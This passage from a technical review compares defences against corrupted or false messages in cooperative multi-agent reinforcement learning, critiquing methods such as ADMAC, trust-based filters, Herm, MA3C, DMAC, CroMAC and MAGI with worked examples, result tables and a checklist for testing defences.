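Of the four attacks, only Gaussian noise differed in kind from those used in training, and it was the weakest. One of the others picks from random messages like those used in training, and two follow gradients, as the other training attack does. Yu and colleagues correctly point out that the resulting messages have different distributions. However, they don't specify whether the gradient attacks took the estimator into account, and they trained no attacker over whole episodes. An adaptive attacker could learn to send the receiver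 to places it hasn't searched yet. Nothing in the receiver's memory would contradict such a message, so the estimator would be unlikely to lower its weight.

### When a true message looks false

The table could also describe a case where message 3 is true and comes from the scout who has seen the collapsed bridge, while messages 1 and 2 come from honest agents who haven't. The same weights then reverse a correct decision, and the receiver goes left, onto the bridge, with 85% probability.

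ADMAC's labels would be correct in this case. With honest messages the receiver would have gone right, so the scout's message counts as reliable and the other two as unreliable. But the estimator has to predict the label from one message and the receiver's own experience. If an attacker can send the same warning when the bridge is intact, the inputs may be identical, in which case no amount of training would let the estimator tell the true warning from the false one.

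For such inputs, the estimator's best output is the share of similar training examples that were reliable, which depends on how many messages the defender altered. Suppose 3% of honest messages are warnings that the receiver can't check, and 3% of altered messages look identical to them. Yu and colleagues describe altering two thirds of the training messages, so only a third of these warnings would be genuine and their weight would settle near 0.33. The settings in the paper's appendix imply that half were altered, which would give 0.5. If an attacker in deployment alters one message in ten, 90% of the warnings are genuine, and either weight is far too low. A defender can reduce this error by training on the proportion of altered messages expected in use.

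The labels also don't reflect how much harm a mistake does. If a detour lowers the reward by 2 and driving onto a collapsed bridge lowers it by 100, the warning is worth heeding whenever the chance that it is true exceeds 2%. The estimator's training penalises a missed warning no more than any other wrong label.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that reliability is hard to judge when messages carry unique information, and that ADMAC is less robust in such settings. This is a serious limitation because agents communicate mainly to share what the others can't see. Scaling a message down instead of deleting it helps somewhat, since a strong warning can still influence the decision at a low weight, but so can a strong false warning.

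### A filter for drones that are already trained

ADMAC requires a policy with a particular structure. The filter in *Trust-Based Information Filtering for Robust Decentralized Execution of Pre-Trained MARL Policies* (Rudzītis and Chiumento, University of Twente, 2025) works with an already trained policy and needs no examples of attacks.

They tested it on three simulated drones that fly in a V formation on a plane. The drones broadcast their positions, so this isn't a learned communication protocol. The filter learns what normal messages look like from 100 undisturbed flights, which supply about 60,000 examples. It then checks each new message on several points:

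- How much has the message changed since the previous step?
- How does it differ from what the other drones report?
- Does the reported movement fit the drone's earlier velocity?
- Does the drone's place fit the rest of the formation?

The filter combines the evidence using a method called Local Outlier Factor, which compares how densely past examples surround the new message with how densely they surround its 20 nearest neighbours. If the message lies in an unusually empty region, the filter classifies it as an outlier and gives the policy the average of recent messages from the same drone instead. Each message is either fully trusted or replaced, and no trust score carries over to the next step. Rudzītis and Chiumento also tried extending the drone's latest trend by one step, but averaging reduced the formation error 13% more effectively.

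The tests disturbed messages with random noise, with a constant offset or by freezing them at an old value. The filter detected these faults with an F1 score of 0.999, where 1 means no missed faults and no false alarms. Checking only the change since the previous step gave 0.997, while only comparing drones with one another gave 0.623. Despite the filter's accuracy, the formation error fell by only 6.8% on average.

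| Condition | Reduction in formation error |
|---|---|
| Random noise | 9.5% |
| Constant offset | 6.8% |
| Frozen messages | 3.8% |
| 10% of messages corrupted | 8.3% |
| 20% of messages corrupted | 6.1% |
| 30% of messages corrupted | 6.0% |

Near-perfect detection may have brought only a small benefit because the replacement message is poor. An average of past positions lags behind a moving drone. If the drone flies one metre per step, the average of its previous five positions is three metres behind its current one. But lag can't be the full explanation, because extending the trend avoids most of it and did worse. The messages may also matter little in this task. Each drone senses its own position and its distance from its assigned place, so it can probably hold formation fairly well with bad messages.

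We view the detection accuracy of 0.999 with some caution. Rudzītis and Chiumento set the filter to treat the most unusual 5% of the normal examples as outliers, so we would expect it to reject about 5% of new honest messages too. That is hard to reconcile with such a high accuracy unless the test contained very few honest messages.

This filter can rate a false message as reliable if the message changes slowly. An attacker that shifts a reported position by one centimetre per step moves it two metres over a 200-step flight without any sudden jump. The checks on the formation might eventually catch this, but they were the weaker checks. Rudzītis and Chiumento left attackers that imitate normal behaviour for future work.

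This filter may handle a true but surprising message worse than ADMAC does. When a drone swerves to avoid a bird, its position changes abruptly, in a way that may not appear in 100 ordinary flights. The filter would give the drone's neighbours a position close to where it was a few steps ago, just when they need to avoid it. Defenders should therefore include emergency manoeuvres in the normal recordings. If the messages are learned, defenders should also test whether honest ones change smoothly, because the filter's best check would be much less useful for vectors that switch between clusters.

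### Messages built from long random vectors

In October 2026 Song and colleagues proposed changing the form of the messages so that corruption does less harm. Their method, Herm, uses hyperdimensional computing, which represents each concept as a long random vector. Two such vectors are almost perpendicular. With $D$ entries each, their cosine similarity averages 0 with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{D}$, or about 0.06 for 256 entries.

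All agents share dictionaries of these vectors for objects, attributes and values. Two operations combine them. Binding joins two vectors into a new one that resembles neither, as in "row = 5". It uses circular convolution,

$$(a \otimes b)_k = \sum_{j=0}^{D-1} a_j\, b_{(k-j) \bmod D}.$$

Bundling adds vectors, and the sum stays similar to each of its parts. A predator could bind "row" to 5 and "column" to 3, bundle the two, and bind the result to "prey 2". It could then bundle that with what it knows about other objects. Song and colleagues also add the sender's last few actions, encoded in the same way.

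To find the row of prey 2, the receiver reverses the binding with "prey 2" and then with "row". This gives a noisy vector, and the receiver picks the dictionary value most similar to it. Close numerical values have similar vectors, so a small decoding error tends to give a nearby value.

The number of entries in a vector matters because every extra fact in the message adds interference. In a bundle of 16 unrelated vectors, scaled to length 1, each vector has a similarity of about 0.25 to the bundle. This similarity is four standard deviations above chance with 256 entries but only two with 64. With 256 entries, random noise as strong as the entire message changes the similarity to any one dictionary vector by only about 0.06, so the receiver can usually still pick out the right value.

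An attacker can replace one of the 16 facts with another by moving the message by about 0.35, roughly a third of the strength of that harmless noise. Long vectors protect a message against random noise because it rarely points in a meaningful direction, but an attacker with the dictionaries can calculate such a direction.

### What the noise tests found

The clearest test of recovery uses MAIC, an existing method in which agents send each other scores for possible actions. Song and colleagues encoded these scores as long vectors and had the receivers decode them. The table gives success rates without noise and at the strongest noise level.

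| Task | Message | No noise | Strongest noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway, four agents | Plain scores | 100% | 20.0% |
| Hallway, four agents | 256 entries | 98.4% | 44.6% |
| Hallway, four agents | 512 entries | 100% | 85.5% |
| Hallway, four agents | 1,024 entries | 100% | 100% |
| StarCraft, five agents | Plain scores | 78.8% | 16.6% |
| StarCraft, five agents | 1,024 entries | 70.6% | 34.6% |

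In the simple Hallway task, where agents move along separate lines, recovery works very well if the messages are long enough. In StarCraft, agents have more scores to encode, and performance drops by eight percentage points even with 1,024-entry messages and no noise.

Herm's own agents act on messages without decoding them. A receiver binds each incoming message to its own message, takes a weighted sum of the results, and passes it through one trained layer to its action network. Most messages had between 64 and 256 entries. The team used random noise and two gradient attacks to compare Herm with CroMAC, which learns its messages and certifies decisions against small changes, and with MAIC combined with AME's subset voting.

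| Task | Method | No attack | One large step | Five steps, size 0.3 | Five steps, size 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, 5m_large | CroMAC | 16.3 | 0.5 | 9.2 | 1.6 |
| StarCraft, 5m_large | MAIC with AME | 48.9 | 15.1 | 42.0 | 36.0 |
| StarCraft, 5m_large | Herm | 67.2 | 18.6 | 43.5 | 33.9 |
| StarCraft, 5z_vs_1ul | CroMAC | 64.5 | 0.8 | 31.4 | 24.7 |
| StarCraft, 5z_vs_1ul | MAIC with AME | 77.8 | 6.2 | 65.2 | 37.5 |
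| StarCraft, 5z_vs_1ul | Herm | 79.0 | 25.1 | 63.5 | 58.5 |
| Hallway, four agents | CroMAC | 99.3 | 0.0 | 39.5 | 17.3 |
| Hallway, four agents | MAIC with AME | 5.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Hallway, four agents | Herm | 100 | 92.7 | 100 | 97.5 |

*Success rates in per cent. The large step has size 0.5.*

Herm usually did best, but part of its lead came from better performance without attacks. In the first StarCraft task, the strongest five-step attack cut Herm's success rate by half and that of MAIC with AME by only about a quarter. Song and colleagues suggest that gradients pass easily through Herm's single trained layer, which helps gradient-based attacks.

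The comparison also puts AME at a disadvantage. AME assumes that most messages are clean, but the random noise disturbed every channel, and the gradient attacks seem to have done the same. In a team of five, AME's guarantee wouldn't hold at the subset sizes used here even if only one message were corrupted. The Hallway figures reflect this setup more than they reflect voting, since plain MAIC solves that task every time without noise.

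A test that swaps one component of Herm at a time raises a further doubt. On two foraging maps, Song and colleagues replaced the hyperdimensional messages with learned vectors and kept the weighting. Under the strongest noise on the larger map, Herm's score fell from 96.1 to 81.8, and the score of the version with learned vectors fell from 74.3 to 60.3. Both lost about 14 points, as they did on the smaller map. On these maps, the hyperdimensional messages clearly improved teamwork but did little to reduce the damage from noise.

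### False messages in the right format

None of these tests included a false message that was correctly encoded. An attacker with the dictionaries can encode "no enemy here" correctly, and the receiver will recover exactly that. Keeping the dictionaries secret would hinder an outsider, but a hacked teammate already has them. Standen and colleagues describe the same limit for a simpler defence that moves each received message to the nearest valid one. This removes small changes, but the attacker can still replace one valid message with another. How well it works depends on how many valid messages there are and how far apart they lie.

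Herm's weights can even favour such a message. To learn about its surroundings, a receiver gives more weight to observations that differ from its own, because they add more information. Suppose three teammates' messages have similarities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 to the receiver's. Of the weight given to teammates, the third gets 53% and the others 24% each. This helps the scout at the bridge, whose warning ADMAC or a vote might suppress, but a message describing an invented scene gets the same extra weight.

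Agents can also report a surprising observation only if the dictionary has an entry for it. If designers never included a vector for a collapsed bridge, the scout can't report one, and numbers outside the expected range have no entry of their own. Learned messages don't have this restriction, although they may also fail to convey an event that never occurred in training. But readable messages are easier to check, because a receiver could decode each claim and compare it with what it has seen. Song and colleagues did not try this.

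### Judging senders by their record

When neither the message nor the receiver's own experience can settle whether a warning is true, the sender's record may help. *Confidence Boosts Trust-Based Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Robot Systems* (2025) assumes that each transmission from robot $j$ to robot $i$ comes with an observation $\alpha_{ij}$ between 0 and 1, where values above one half suggest a legitimate sender. The receiver adds these up,

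$$\beta_{ij}(t) = \sum_{s=0}^{t}\left(\alpha_{ij}(s) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right),$$

and bases the sender's weight on the history. A single misleading observation then has little effect, and a legitimate scout keeps its weight however unlikely its news.

The same slow change in trust helps an agent that turns hostile later. If a sender earns observations of 0.7 for 20 steps, its total reaches 4. After a takeover that lowers them to 0.1, the total takes ten more transmissions to return to zero. A receiver that trusts any sender with a positive total would accept nearly all of those messages, and in many tasks a single hostile message is enough to do harm. The method also depends on the observations being informative. If they come only from checking message content, a plausible false message raises trust in the sender, while a true but unexpected one lowers it.

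## Training the team against generated attacks

A defender who can still retrain the team can use adversarial training, in which agents practise under attack until they learn to use messages more carefully. This is an alternative to using filters, votes or trust weights to assess messages as they arrive. Yu and colleagues describe adversarial training as the most frequently used way to make agents robust. Blumenkamp and Prorok used a simple form of it when they retrained their team with a self-interested newcomer.

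The defender generates attacks on the current team, trains the team while those attacks corrupt its messages, then updates the attacks against the improved team and repeats the process. Like Xue and colleagues' filter, this training aims for a high return against the most harmful attacker. Unlike the filter, it changes the agents' policies, so receivers can learn to check a message against their own observations.

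### Why one attacker is not enough

If an attacker always reports the prey two columns too far to the right, the predators can learn to walk two columns to the left of any reported position, which cancels the attack. But a new attacker that shifts reports two columns to the left then sends them four columns off, twice the error it would have caused before the training. The predators also end up two columns off when a report is honest.

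If both attacks occur in training, no fixed correction works, and the predators have to look for other evidence. Training against the two attackers in turn may not teach them to do this, because the team can forget the first attacker while it adapts to the second. The team therefore needs to train against several different attackers at once, which is how Xue and colleagues trained their filters. Even this may not be enough if the attacks are too strong. Sun and colleagues let their attackers send any valid message, and their adversarially trained team was no more robust than an undefended one.

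### Attackers that work as a team

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024) present MA3C, a method that trains a team against a varied population of attackers, in *Communication-robust multi-agent learning by adaptable auxiliary multi-agent adversary generation*. The paper appeared in *Frontiers of Computer Science* in December 2024, but the experiments are older, since a preprint came out in May 2023. An earlier method, in *Robust Multi-Agent Coordination via Evolutionary Generation of Auxiliary Adversarial Attackers*, similarly used evolving attackers against agents' actions.

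An MA3C attacker can alter every message in the team at every step. A team of $N$ agents that all message each other has $N(N-1)$ channels. With ten agents and messages of 16 numbers, a single network would have to output 1,440 numbers per step, which is hard to learn. Yuan and colleagues divide the work among $N$ smaller policies, one for each sender. Each policy receives only its sender's observations and outputs a separate change for each of that sender's messages, or 144 numbers in this example.

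The $N$ policies learn to cooperate, and all receive the same reward, which is the negative of the team's reward. During training, a shared value network estimates how much harm their combined changes will do. One policy can therefore learn to mislead a receiver while another hides the evidence. In a separate test, attackers trained this way did more damage than a single network controlling all the channels, and both did far more than random noise.

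The attackers add a vector to each message, and Yuan and colleagues limit the vector's size because they think robustness to unlimited changes is almost impossible. AME instead permits any change, but only to a minority of the messages.

### Keeping the attackers different

MA3C normally keeps 20 attackers. To measure how much they differ, Yuan and colleagues look at how the team behaves under each one, since two attackers might send quite different vectors with the same result. They record $m$ episodes $\tau_j^1, \dots, \tau_j^m$ of the team under attacker $j$, and a network $f$ turns each episode into a vector. The average describes the attacker:

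$$z_j = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} f(\tau_j^k).$$

The distance between the vectors $z_i$ and $z_j$ measures how much attackers $i$ and $j$ differ. To make these vectors informative, a second network has to predict the next state of the game from $z_j$ and the current state. The network can do this well only if $z_j$ records how the attack changes the team's behaviour.

Training then repeats four steps:

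1. Pick a quarter of the attackers at random and train a new version of each against the current team.
2. Compute a vector for each new attacker and find the most similar attacker in the population.
3. If the distance between them exceeds a threshold, add the new attacker and discard the oldest one. Otherwise keep whichever of the two similar attackers does more harm.
4. Train the team for a while, drawing one attacker at random for each episode.

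In the StarCraft task where an Overseer guides two Roaches, the final 20 attackers had learned several ways to harm the team. One made a Roach wander off and leave its partner to fight alone. Another altered the Overseer's messages so that both Roaches went to the wrong place, and a third caused the units to stop communicating during the battle.

The rule in step 3 discards attackers by age, so a weak newcomer can replace a strong older attacker, and the team may then lose its resistance to the older attack. The objective in step 4 is the team's average return over the population, which can be high even if the team fails against one attacker. For example, a set of policies with a return of 20 against each of 19 attackers and zero against the last averages 19. Training favors it over a set that gets 18 against all 20, although a real intruder could always choose the attack that works.

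### How MA3C did against new attackers

Yuan and colleagues combined MA3C with three communication methods: NDQ, TarMAC and a plain method in which agents broadcast their observations. They used two StarCraft tasks, a traffic junction, Hallway and Gold Panner. In Hallway, agents have to reach a goal at the same moment. In Gold Panner, three agents start in different regions and must load the gold together, but only one of them can see it, so that agent has to guide the others.

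The most useful test used attackers that the teams had not faced in training. Against these attackers, a team trained without attacks never succeeded in one of the Hallway tasks. A team trained with random noise coped with noise, but the trained attackers reduced its success rate in a Hallway task by 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. This confirms that training against noise gives little protection against a trained attacker.

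MA3C also did better than training against a single evolving attacker, even though Yuan and colleagues had strengthened that baseline with a pool of the attacker's earlier versions. In several tasks, the baseline also lost some performance when messages were not attacked.

In Gold Panner, the new attackers lowered MA3C's performance by 7%. The drop was 21% for a version that kept a population without making it varied, and 19% for one that measured variety with a simpler network. Variety therefore helped, but almost only when it was measured with a transformer, which can pick out the moments that distinguish two episodes.

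A large population mattered less. In the four-region version of Gold Panner, five attackers worked about as well as 20. A distance threshold of 0.25 worked best. Yuan and colleagues explain that a higher threshold neglects the attackers' strength, but under their rule, fewer newcomers would count as different at a higher threshold, so strength would decide more often. A higher threshold more likely hurts by reducing the variety of attackers.

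The main text doesn't specify whether the new attackers were trained against each finished team or against another team. They would be adaptive attackers only if they were trained against the team they attack, so a defender who uses MA3C should test the finished team with attackers trained against it.

AME did much worse than MA3C against the new attackers, but the comparison put AME at a disadvantage because the attackers changed every message and AME needs most messages to be clean. Several of the teams also had only two or three agents, too few for AME's guarantee to hold. MA3C still did better than AME in another test by Yuan and colleagues, where attackers corrupted only some of the agents' messages.

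Two further tests allowed larger changes to messages than the limit used in training. Every method did worse as the limit rose, but MA3C kept the highest win rate throughout in the Overseer task. Yuan and colleagues also raised the limit from 1 to 5 in Hallway and from 2 to 15 in Gold Panner, and let the MA3C team continue training. It adapted better than a team that started from scratch or one that had only practised without attacks. This is useful for a defender who underestimated an attacker, but the team needs the extra training before it is protected.

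### Masking the channels that matter most

An attacker that can alter messages in many ways takes a lot of computation to train. *Robust Multi-agent Communication Based on Decentralization-Oriented Adversarial Training* (April 2025) introduces DMAC, a method that uses a simpler attacker that can only block messages. DMAC is designed for teams like T2MAC's, where a few channels carry most of the communication. The attacker learns which channels the team relies on most and masks them, and the team trains under these masks to learn to spread its reliance across more channels.

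In simplified form, with $\pi$ for the team's policies, $b_{ij}^t = 0$ if the adversary masks the message from agent $j$ to agent $i$ at step $t$ and $b_{ij}^t = 1$ otherwise, the objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\, \min_{b}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t \,\Big|\, \text{agent } i \text{ receives } b_{ij}^t\, m_{ij}^t\Big].$$

An adversary that masks message channels needs a limit on how many it can mask, or a penalty for each one. Otherwise it could mask them all, and the team would then learn to play without messages.

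An invented example shows why the masks change what the team learns. A receiver gets messages from four teammates, one of which is a hub with a good view of the target. If the receiver relies on the hub alone, the team succeeds in 90% of episodes, but in only 30% when the hub's channel is blocked. If the receiver combines all four messages, the team succeeds in 86% of episodes, and in 75% when any one channel is blocked.

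Ordinary training favours relying on the hub, which succeeds in 90% of episodes, over combining the messages, which succeeds in 86%. If the adversary blocks the most important channel in a share $q$ of episodes, the success rates become $90 - 60q$ per cent for relying on the hub and $86 - 11q$ per cent for combining the messages. Combining is better once $q$ exceeds about 8%, so fairly rare blocking is enough to change the policy. The change lowers the success rate without attacks by four percentage points.

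The example also shows that testing for the benefit of spreading reliance across channels requires an attacker that knows or learns which channel to block. An attacker that blocks one of the four channels at random hits the hub a quarter of the time, so a team that relies on the hub still succeeds in 75% of episodes on average, which is no worse than the team that spreads its reliance.

The DMAC paper applies this training to T2MAC and I2C and presents the resulting teams as more robust. It compares win rates with and without attacks and measures how evenly each team spreads its communication. All three measurements are needed because a team could spread its messages evenly and still play badly.

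Training with missing messages only partly prepares agents for false ones, because a blocked message is easy to recognise and a false one can look normal. Spreading reliance across messages still reduces the influence of any one false message, but the agents get no practice in rejecting it. Masks also cannot create a second source of information. If only the Overseer can see the enemy, blocking its channel teaches the Roaches to search on their own.

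### Bounding small changes to every message

CroMAC, the method in *Robust Multi-agent Communication via Multi-view Message Certification* (2023), trains the team without training an attacker. It assumes an attacker can change every message, but each entry by at most $\epsilon$. It calculates a range that covers all such changes and trains the agents to make the same decision throughout that range.

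CroMAC treats messages as different views of the same situation. For each message $j$, the receiver's encoder computes an estimate $\mu_j$ of a vector that describes the situation, and a variance $\sigma_j^2$ that expresses how uncertain the estimate is. The receiver combines the estimates entry by entry, giving more weight to the more certain ones:

$$\mu = \frac{\sum_j \mu_j/\sigma_j^2}{\sum_j 1/\sigma_j^2}.$$

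If two messages give estimates of 2 and 6 with variances of 1 and 4, the combined estimate is 2.8.

The ranges come from interval bound propagation. If each input to a linear layer $Wm + b$ can change by up to $\epsilon$, each output can change by at most $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights in its row of $W$. With weights of 0.5 and −0.2 and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the output can change by at most 0.07. The method repeats the calculation layer by layer until it has a lowest and highest possible value for each action, where an action's value is the return the agent expects after taking it.

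Suppose the best action has a value of 5, with a range from 4.2 to 5.8, and another has a value of 3, with a range from 2.4 to 4.5. The ranges overlap by 0.3, so a message change within the limit might reverse the choice. CroMAC's training penalises this overlap multiplied by 2, the difference between the values, because confusing two equally good actions does no harm. Once the ranges no longer overlap, no change within the limit can make the other action look better.

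This guarantee covers changes to the combined vector, but attackers change messages. The paper therefore tries to bound how far the combined vector can move when each message entry changes by $\epsilon$. The derivation subtracts the uncertainties of two estimates when it should add them. If the two contribute $0.5\epsilon$ and $0.4\epsilon$, the correct total is $0.9\epsilon$, but the paper's formula gives $0.1\epsilon$. The formula also contains differences between messages, which don't vanish as $\epsilon$ shrinks, so the bound isn't proportional to $\epsilon$, contrary to the paper's claim.

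In practice, the designers assume that the combined vector moves by at most $\kappa\epsilon$ and choose $\kappa$ by experiment. In Hallway, $\kappa = 3$ worked best. Another gap is that the ranges in training start from a vector computed from the full state of the environment, while the receiver only learns to imitate that vector from its messages. The paper describes the link between messages and action values as implicit. Under the definition of a certificate used here, CroMAC has a certificate for its internal vector but not for the messages.

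The experiments are therefore the main evidence that it offers protection. The table shows success rates in per cent. The attacks follow the gradient in one or several steps, and the last column shows results for the largest change tested.

| Task | Method | No attack | Random noise | One step, size as in training | Several steps | One step, largest size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway | CroMAC | 93 | 91 | 91 | 92 | 66 |
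| Hallway | AME | 98 | 93 | 62 | 43 | 10 |
| Foraging | CroMAC | 71 | 72 | 64 | 61 | 30 |
| Foraging | AME | 77 | 72 | 47 | 58 | 29 |
| Traffic junction | CroMAC | 31 | 46 | 37 | 31 | 32 |
| Traffic junction | AME | 12 | 13 | 12 | 15 | 13 |
| StarCraft | CroMAC | 65 | 64 | 59 | 53 | 34 |
| StarCraft | AME | 38 | 52 | 38 | 51 | 43 |

*Averages over five random seeds. Some margins are very wide, up to 39 percentage points either way for CroMAC in Hallway.*

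In Hallway, CroMAC held up well against attacks of the size it was trained for, but much less well against larger ones. At the largest attack size, its lead almost disappeared in foraging, and it fell behind AME in StarCraft. Here too, the attacks disturbed every channel, which put AME at a disadvantage. CroMAC did far worse in Song and colleagues' later comparison with Herm, where it almost never succeeded against an attack that used a single large gradient step.

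### Compressing what messages carry

A message often carries details that don't affect the receiver's decision, and noise in those details can still disturb its network. Ding, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Efficient and Robust Multi-Agent Communication via Graph Information Bottleneck*, train agents to leave such details out. Their method, MAGI, minimises

$$-I(Y; M) + \beta\, I(D; M),$$

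where $M$ is the information that a receiver extracts from its neighbours, $Y$ the chosen actions, and $D$ the agents' features together with the graph of who can communicate with whom. Mutual information, $I$, measures how much one variable reveals about another. The first term rewards $M$ for predicting the actions, and the second penalises everything else it reveals about $D$. The number $\beta$ sets the balance.

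Neither term can be computed exactly, so MAGI trains on estimates of their bounds. One part of the estimated penalty grows as the weights a receiver gives its neighbours become less equal. With four neighbours, it ranges from 0 when the weights are equal to about 1.39 when one neighbour has all the weight. MAGI therefore discourages reliance on a single hub, as DMAC does, but without an adversary.

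Ding and colleagues tested MAGI against TarMAC and MAGIC, another method that uses attention on a graph. Removing links at random did little harm, so they used gradients to find damaging changes to the graph. The table gives win rates in MMM3, a StarCraft task.

| Attack | TarMAC | MAGIC | MAGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in features, chosen changes to links | 45.4% | 56.1% | 71.3% |
| Chosen changes to features and links | 39.2% | 49.1% | 67.3% |
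| Changed links to a few chosen agents | 42.4% | 51.8% | 65.1% |

Removing the information bottleneck lowered MAGI's win rate under noise and changed links from 82.9% to 60.1% in one task and from 93.0% to 69.4% in another. This is better evidence for the bottleneck than the comparison with other methods, because only the bottleneck changed. The exact rates are less certain, since MAGI's win rate in the same test was only 57.8% in MMM3. The strength of the noise may explain the difference.

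MAGI has no certificate of robustness to message changes, whatever their size. Limiting how much information a message carries doesn't limit the harm a false one can do. A message compressed to a single bit, for "prey on the left" or "prey on the right", contains nothing irrelevant, yet an attacker who flips it sends the receiver the wrong way. Compression gives noise fewer ways to affect the decision, but it keeps the content that matters most to an attacker. Ding and colleagues did not train an attacker to choose false messages over whole episodes.

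In *Robust Event-Triggered Integrated Communication and Control with Graph Information Bottleneck Optimization*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) combine the same principle with agents that send messages only when certain events occur, to save bandwidth by not exchanging redundant information.

### What the training costs

All four methods change how the team learns, so a defender who can't retrain the agents has to use a filter instead. MA3C and DMAC also need a safe place to train the attackers. According to the CroMAC paper, adversarial training on physical machines could damage them. CroMAC needs the full state of the environment during training, which a simulator can supply but a recording from the agents' sensors may not.

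| Method | What it adds to training | Corruption it prepares for | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| MA3C | A population of attackers | Limited changes to any message | None |
| DMAC | An adversary that masks channels | Loss of important channels | None |
| CroMAC | Calculated ranges for action values | Changes of at most $\epsilon$ per entry | For the internal vector only |
| MAGI | A penalty on unnecessary information | Noise and small changes to features or links | None |

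MA3C probably takes the most computing time. With a population of 20 attackers, each update trains five new ones. Yuan and colleagues allowed 500,000 samples for each attacker in a separate test, and at that rate one update would take 2.5 million samples before the team began training. They acknowledge the extra training and hope to reduce it. Using the smaller population of five attackers would reduce it. DMAC's adversary has a simpler task because it only chooses which channels to block, while CroMAC and MAGI train no attacker.

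In deployment, a team trained with MA3C or DMAC runs as before, without its attackers and without the extra computation of AME's repeated votes or a filter on each message. Adversarial training therefore suits small robots that have little computing power but can be trained on large machines.

The effect on performance without attacks depends on the settings. When nobody attacked it, CroMAC performed nearly as well as a team with undisturbed communication, but according to its paper, too large a $\kappa$ makes the policy too smooth to act well. MA3C can also lose performance if the attackers are so strong that ignoring all messages becomes the best response. A defender can detect this by blocking the messages after training. If the return hardly changes, the team has become robust by ignoring them.

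None of these methods prepares a team for every kind of false message. MA3C limits how much its attackers can change a message, which can stop them from swapping one valid message for another, the kind of swap made in Standen and colleagues' test of RIAL. A higher limit would allow such swaps, but an attacker that delays a true message until the prey has moved may still produce a pattern the team has never seen.

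## Choosing a defence and checking that it is general

A defender often has few defences to choose from, because each has requirements that many teams can't meet. Agents that don't know where their teammates are can't use a filter that compares neighbours. An operator who bought sealed software can't use a defence that requires retraining the policies inside it.

| Defence | Known positions | Labelled attacks | Honest majority | Change to the team | Other requirements |
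|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing neighbours' observations | Yes | No | No, but a preset limit on false senders | New messages and retraining | Overlapping views |
| Comparing a sender's actions with its messages | Yes | No | No | Agents must send their observations | Receivers see senders act |
| Detecting and rebuilding false messages | No | Yes, with the original messages | No | None | A simulator |
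| Voting over subsets of messages | No | No | Yes | Retraining on random subsets | At least four agents |
| Weighting messages by estimated reliability | No | Yes | No | A policy that scores each message separately | Discrete actions, a simulator |
| Outlier filter for drones | Yes | No | No | None | Messages that change smoothly |
| Hyperdimensional messages | No | No | No | New messages and retraining | A shared dictionary |
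| Training against generated attacks | No | No | No | Retraining | A simulator |
| Bounding small changes | No | No | No | Retraining | The full state during training |
| Compressing messages | No | No | No | Retraining | None |

The column on changes to the team usually narrows the choice fastest. If the policies and messages can't change, only the rebuilding filter and the outlier filter remain, and the outlier filter was built for drones that broadcast their positions. If retraining is possible, the choice then depends on the kind of corruption expected. Voting can handle any replacement of a minority of messages, so it suits a team in which one robot might be hacked. Bounding covers small changes to every message, which is closer to interference on a shared radio channel.

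A defence applied in training can also be combined with one applied during an attack. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks and defences in multi-agent reinforcement learning, Standen, Kim and Szabo (2023) expect the two together to protect better than either does alone, but they did not test this. A defender who combines retraining with a message filter should retrain the team before fitting the filter, since retraining can change what normal messages look like.

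### How researchers tested defences before 2023

The survey found little testing of message attacks. Of the 57 papers on attacks and defences for learning agents in its final set, two dealt with altered messages and two with malicious senders. One of these four concerned object recognition instead of reinforcement learning.

Standen and colleagues also found that researchers had tested many defences only against the attack each was designed to stop. Of the 28 entries in the survey's tables of defences, 13 list the effect on performance as "not evaluated". That count is slightly too high because it includes the Gaussian-process filter, which Mitchell and colleagues did test on an honest team.

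Mitchell and colleagues had trained a sender against their filter in 2020, and Xue and colleagues had retrained their attacker against theirs, although the survey described attackers that evade detection in reinforcement learning as apparently unstudied. These two studies were exceptions, so a defender who reads a paper from this period should check whether its attacker was trained against the defence.

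### Six steps for checking a defence

The steps below go roughly from cheap to expensive. A defence that fails an early one may not be worth testing further.

1. Measure clean performance with the defence switched on and with it switched off.
2. Train a team that never communicates, and measure its return on the same task.
3. Attack the team with random messages and with a trained attacker, with and without the defence.
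4. Freeze the defended team and train the attacker again, this time against the defence.
5. Vary the number of attackers, and go beyond the number that the defence is supposed to withstand.
6. Repeat the earlier steps with another communication protocol.

The team in step 2 is trained without messages. It is the right comparison because a defender who decides to switch off the channel can retrain the team to do without it. Blocking the messages of a team trained with them is a different test, since those agents may be helpless without messages, while agents that never had any will have learned to search for themselves. If the defended team earns less under attack than the team in step 2, its messages do more harm than good during an attack.

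The random and trained attacks in step 3 should have the same limits. In step 4, one of the training runs should start from the old attacker. An adaptive attacker can always go back to its old messages, so if the retrained attacker does less damage to the defended team than the old one did, its training has failed and the result can't be used to judge the defence.

For step 5, the tester has to decide what "more attackers" means. Yu and colleagues gave every message the same probability of being attacked and raised that probability. This suits unreliable links, where several messages may fail at once by chance. To check a stated limit on the number of attackers, it is better to corrupt a fixed number of senders and let them coordinate. The tester should also exceed the limit to learn whether protection weakens gradually or disappears with one extra attacker.

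A small change of task can reverse a result, which is one reason for step 6. In Song and colleagues' 2026 experiments, an attack of one gradient step of size 0.1 cut CroMAC's success rate in the four-agent Hallway task from 99.3% to 16.2%. In the five-agent version, the same attack only lowered it from 98.1% to 96.9%, so testing only that version would have made the method look robust. The second protocol should differ from the first in ways that matter to the defence, for example by using discrete messages instead of continuous ones, or attention instead of averaging.

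### Finding the most exposed messages

An attacker that learns by trial and error may miss a weakness, and training one for every setting takes a lot of computation. Standen and colleagues published an attack in 2026 that needs no training. It uses the victim's own network to calculate which messages the victim's decision is most sensitive to, and changes those.

The tester needs the parameters of all the agents, their observations and incoming messages at each step, and a way to alter messages before the agents act. The team's owner has all of this but few intruders do, so the test shows what a very well-informed attacker could achieve.

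The attack applies to agents that estimate a value for each action and choose the action with the highest one. A softmax turns these values $Q(a)$ into probabilities $p(a)$. The tester chooses a function $L$ that grows as the victim's decision gets worse. Standen and colleagues compare three:

$$L_u = -\log p(a_{\text{best}}), \qquad L_m = \log p(a_{\text{worst}}), \qquad L_w = \sum_a \frac{d(a)}{\sum_b d(b)} \log p(a),$$

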